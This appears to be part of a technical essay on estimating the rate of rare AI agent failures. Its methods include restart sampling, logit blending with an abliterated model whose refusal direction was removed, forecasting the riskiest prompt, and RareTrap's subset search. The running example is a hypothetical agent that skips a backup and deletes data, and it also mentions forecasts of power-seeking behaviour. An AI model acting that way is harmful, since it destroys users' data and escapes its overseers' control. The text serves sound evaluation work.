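The backup agent's failure requires two decisions, each much more common than the failure itself, so a tester can measure their rates separately. Running the target up to the backup decision 10,000 times produces about 100 runs that skip the backup. Restarting each of those runs 500 times from that point produces 50,000 continuations, of which about 100 delete the data. Multiplying the two rates gives μ with a relative standard error of about 14%, assuming the chance of deletion is about the same in all 100 runs. Naive Monte Carlo would need 2.5 million complete runs to reach the same precision.

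This is a manual version of weighted-ensemble sampling, and it needs only responses from the API. It can still work when the agent's reasoning is hidden. OpenAI lets developers send the encrypted reasoning back with the next request, so a tester can restart the agent between turns with its earlier reasoning intact, provided the test software can also restore the files.

This method works only when each decision is common enough for the tester to estimate its probability by counting. If the target deletes the data with probability 10⁻⁶ after skipping the backup, the second stage needs 100 million continuations for 10% precision. The tester also can't restart the model partway through a stretch of hidden reasoning. If an agent reasons its way to the deletion through ten unlikely steps in one such stretch, the tester has to treat them as a single, extremely unlikely decision.

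Counting can also replace the target's log-probabilities in an importance weight, but it has the same limit. Suppose a proposal run reaches the deletion decision, and the tester samples the target's next action 100 times from that point. If the target chooses deletion with probability 0.002, then in 82% of such tests none of the samples will be a deletion, and the run's estimated weight will be zero.

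### Scores from the developer

The developer can compute the probabilities that outsiders can't, so it could score an auditor's runs and return only the total log-weight of each one. This would keep the model's reasoning hidden and reveal far less about the model than thousands of token probabilities, which a competitor could use to train a copy.

The developer would probably have to generate the runs as well, using the target model with the auditor's altered prompt. If the auditor used an unrelated open-weight model as the proposal instead, the importance weights would be unusable. A KL divergence of only 0.1 nats per token adds up to 200 nats over 2,000 tokens, so by the e^L rule the estimate would need about e²⁰⁰ runs. The two models may also split text into different tokens.

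Under this arrangement the auditor has to take a good deal on trust:

- that the developer scored the deployed model, with its real system prompt and sampling settings
- that the denominators are the probabilities logged during generation
- that the totals include the hidden reasoning
- that the developer handed over every run, including the embarrassing ones

The checks from the previous section catch honest mistakes, including most numerical errors in the scoring, but they are nearly useless against a developer that wants a low estimate of the failure rate. Failures contribute so little to the average weight that the developer could divide every failure's weight by 1,000 without noticeably changing the results of these checks.

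An inspector with access to the parameters could recompute the totals. There are only about 200 failures in 1,000 steered runs, and scoring a finished transcript takes much less compute than generating one, so the inspector may as well recompute them all. Checking a random handful is riskier because a few large weights can dominate the estimate in long runs, and a dishonest developer would need to change only those.

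### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Developers often have versions of a model with less safety training, which fail much more often. Logit path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, uses such a version without computing any trajectory weights. It blends the two models' logits at every token:

logits(α) = α × original logits + (1 − α) × unsafe logits

The interpolated policy is the unsafe model at α = 0 and the target at α = 1. The tester measures the failure rate at values of α where failures are common, plots the logarithm of the rate against α, and extends a straight line through the points to α = 1 to estimate the target's failure rate.

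The method's developers tested it on Qwen 3 4B and an "abliterated" copy with the refusal direction removed. Starting at α = 0.95, they moved toward the unsafe model in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 answers at each step, until at least half the answers complied with the harmful request. They then worked back toward the target, drawing between 13 and 100 answers at each step, and stopped when a step produced no compliance. They fitted the line to the logarithms of the remaining compliance rates.

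They report that this needs up to 30 times fewer answers than naive sampling, but the test measured how well the method ranked prompts. They took harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark that the target had never complied with in 100 answers, and split them by whether it complied at least once in 100,000. A method scored well if it usually ranked the requests that the target eventually complied with above the others. Multiplying every estimate by 100 would leave that score unchanged. The 30-fold reduction is therefore useful evidence for someone choosing which prompts to examine, but much weaker evidence that the estimated probabilities are accurate.

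The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but a tuned proposal would have been a stronger baseline. The test used the fully abliterated model as the proposal, without the partial steering, per-token mixing or early return to the target that Angell and colleagues used to stabilize their weights.

There is a reason to expect a roughly straight line. Suppose the outcome depends on one token with two options. Blending the logits makes the log-odds exactly linear in α, and for small probabilities the log-odds are almost the same as the log-probability. Near 50% the two differ, so the line bends there, and the developers left out rates of 50% or more. With several decisions the bend can begin at much lower rates. In the backup example, if each decision is a single yes-or-no token and the usual proposal serves as the unsafe model, the blended models behave as follows:

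| α | Failure rate | Runs for a 10% standard error | Line through this rate and the one above, extended to α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 400 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.033 | 3,000 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 0.0032 | 31,000 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 0.75 | 0.00026 | 380,000 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The true value is 2 × 10⁻⁵. The line that needs the fewest samples gives an estimate seven times too high, and a closer estimate requires measuring rarer failures. Extrapolation also magnifies sampling noise. If the first two rates each have a 10% standard error, the estimate from the line through them has a standard error of about 50%, not counting the error from the bend.

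A more familiar problem is that the line follows whichever kind of failure the unsafe model produces most often. If the unsafe model almost never produces the double wipes from the earlier example, even a perfectly straight line would give an estimate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ when the true value is 3 × 10⁻⁵. The gap could be far larger if the unsafe model mostly fails on purpose and the target mostly fails by accident.

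Blending requires both models' logits at every token, so outsiders with only API access can't use the method. It may suit a model developer that wants to publish failure rates without releasing log-probabilities. Small numerical errors matter less because the method doesn't multiply thousands of ratios together. In principle, the same procedure works for any pass-or-fail test, including one on a whole agent run. The method's developers suggest this extension but tested only answers to single prompts.

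Someone with the logits can also get a guarantee in place of a trend. At each token, the tester limits how much more likely the blended model can make any option than the target would, and returns to the target once the product of those limits reaches a fixed budget C. No trajectory can then be more than C times as likely as under the target, so r ≤ Cμ, and

μ ≥ r/C

With a budget of 10,000 and a failure rate r of 20%, μ is at least 2 × 10⁻⁵, apart from sampling error in r. The backup example needs exactly that budget because it requires a factor of 50 at the first decision and 200 at the second. Using the budget on wording would be wasteful, since allowing a factor of 1.1 at every token would exhaust it in 97 tokens.

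### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates across prompts instead of across models. A developer may test a few thousand prompts before release and then receive billions, and the paper's goal is to predict how dangerous the worst of those later prompts would be.

For each test prompt, they measured the probability that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew with the number of prompts. If p(n) is the failure probability of the riskiest of n prompts, the pattern they used is approximately

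−log p(n) = A × n^(−b)

where A and b come from the riskiest prompts in the test. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the formula shrinks it by a third again for every further factor of ten. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would fail about 0.2% of the time, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%.

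Jones and colleagues reported successful forecasts of behaviours including power-seeking actions and help with dangerous chemistry, for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. Angell and colleagues later made similar predictions for new requests, but their method uses the measured distribution of risks unchanged, so it can't forecast a risk higher than any already observed.

The forecast requires something like μ as an input for every test prompt, rather than producing μ for a fixed task. An outsider would have to estimate those values by repeated sampling, and with 100 answers per prompt, most prompts with a risk well below 1% would get an estimate of zero. If every estimate is zero, there is nothing to extrapolate from. The forecast also assumes that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption that deliberate attackers would violate.

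### RareTrap

RareTrap, introduced by Eshra and colleagues, needs only prompts and responses. It uses subset simulation, an engineering technique that finds rare failures by making small changes to cases that nearly failed. Through an API, a tester can make small changes to the prompt but not to the model's random choices, which are drawn again for each request. RareTrap therefore measures how rare a failure is across prompts.

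Eshra and colleagues build the required probability distribution over prompts from a small open-weight model, the "surrogate". They draw 200 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution, convert them into 40 points in the space where the surrogate represents its tokens, and replace each point with the nearest token. This produces a 40-token prompt whose wording reflects distances in that space rather than what a user might want. A small change to the 200 numbers changes some of the tokens.

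The search then goes in stages:

1. Send 1,000 random prompts to the target and score how severe each response is.
2. Keep the worst 100 and make small random changes to their underlying numbers until there are 1,000 cases again, all at least as severe as the mildest of the 100.
3. Repeat until the worst tenth reaches the failure threshold, then count the share of cases, f, that qualify.

Each completed stage contributes a factor of 0.1, so the estimate after k stages is 0.1ᵏ × f, where f is the final share. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, three stages and a final share of 23.3% gave an estimate of 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ from 3,700 responses. The standard error would be about 17% of the estimate if the samples were independent, but it is larger in practice because the cases in each stage descend from the same 100. Plain sampling would need about 140,000 responses for a 17% error.

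The failure in the tests on commercial models was a response that ran on far too long:

| Model and reasoning effort | Length that counts as failure | Estimated probability | Responses used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 2.33 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 3.35 × 10⁻⁴ | 3,700 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.31 × 10⁻² | 1,900 |

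In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, hidden reasoning used up the allowance, so the user would have received no text. With Claude, the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts, which suggests they were quite odd. That share fell to about 30% by the last stage, as the search moved toward prompts that passed the filter.

Eshra and colleagues also tested ten open-weight models, some of which failed so often that 200 prompts were enough. In those cases RareTrap stopped after its initial random sample, so the estimates come from plain sampling and do not test the search. In four configurations they compared the full method with direct counting, and the average of five runs fell within the 95% interval each time. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities those comparisons cover.

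The larger reservation is that the estimates changed by up to two orders of magnitude when the prompts were built from a different surrogate. Qwen3.8-27B fell into severe repetition on 5% of prompts with one surrogate and 0.09% with another. Both estimates may be right, because they describe different populations of prompts, but neither population resembles the prompts real users write. Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as deployment rates and present them as a way to compare models on equal terms.

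A tester could apply the same search to the backup agent by defining a distribution over realistic tasks that vary in file names, deadlines and directory layouts. The search would also need a score for how close each run came to deleting the data. When the failure is an overlong response, length can serve as the score, since a 5,000-token answer is partway to a 20,000-token one. It is much less clear which of two agents that left the data alone came closer to deleting it.

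### A steered run without a weight

If none of these methods is available, a tester can still learn something useful by steering the target with a prompt and watching it fail. For example, if the backup agent deletes the data when its prompt tells it to be careless, the company learns that the agent's permissions allow the deletion and that no filter stopped it, and can fix both.

The steered failure rate does not estimate μ, and without further assumptions it doesn't bound μ either. A proposal that fails in 20% of runs is compatible with a target that fails once in 50,000 runs, once in a trillion or never. The Markov lower bound can't be computed without importance weights. To get an upper limit on μ, the tester has to go back to running the unsteered target and counting the runs without failures.
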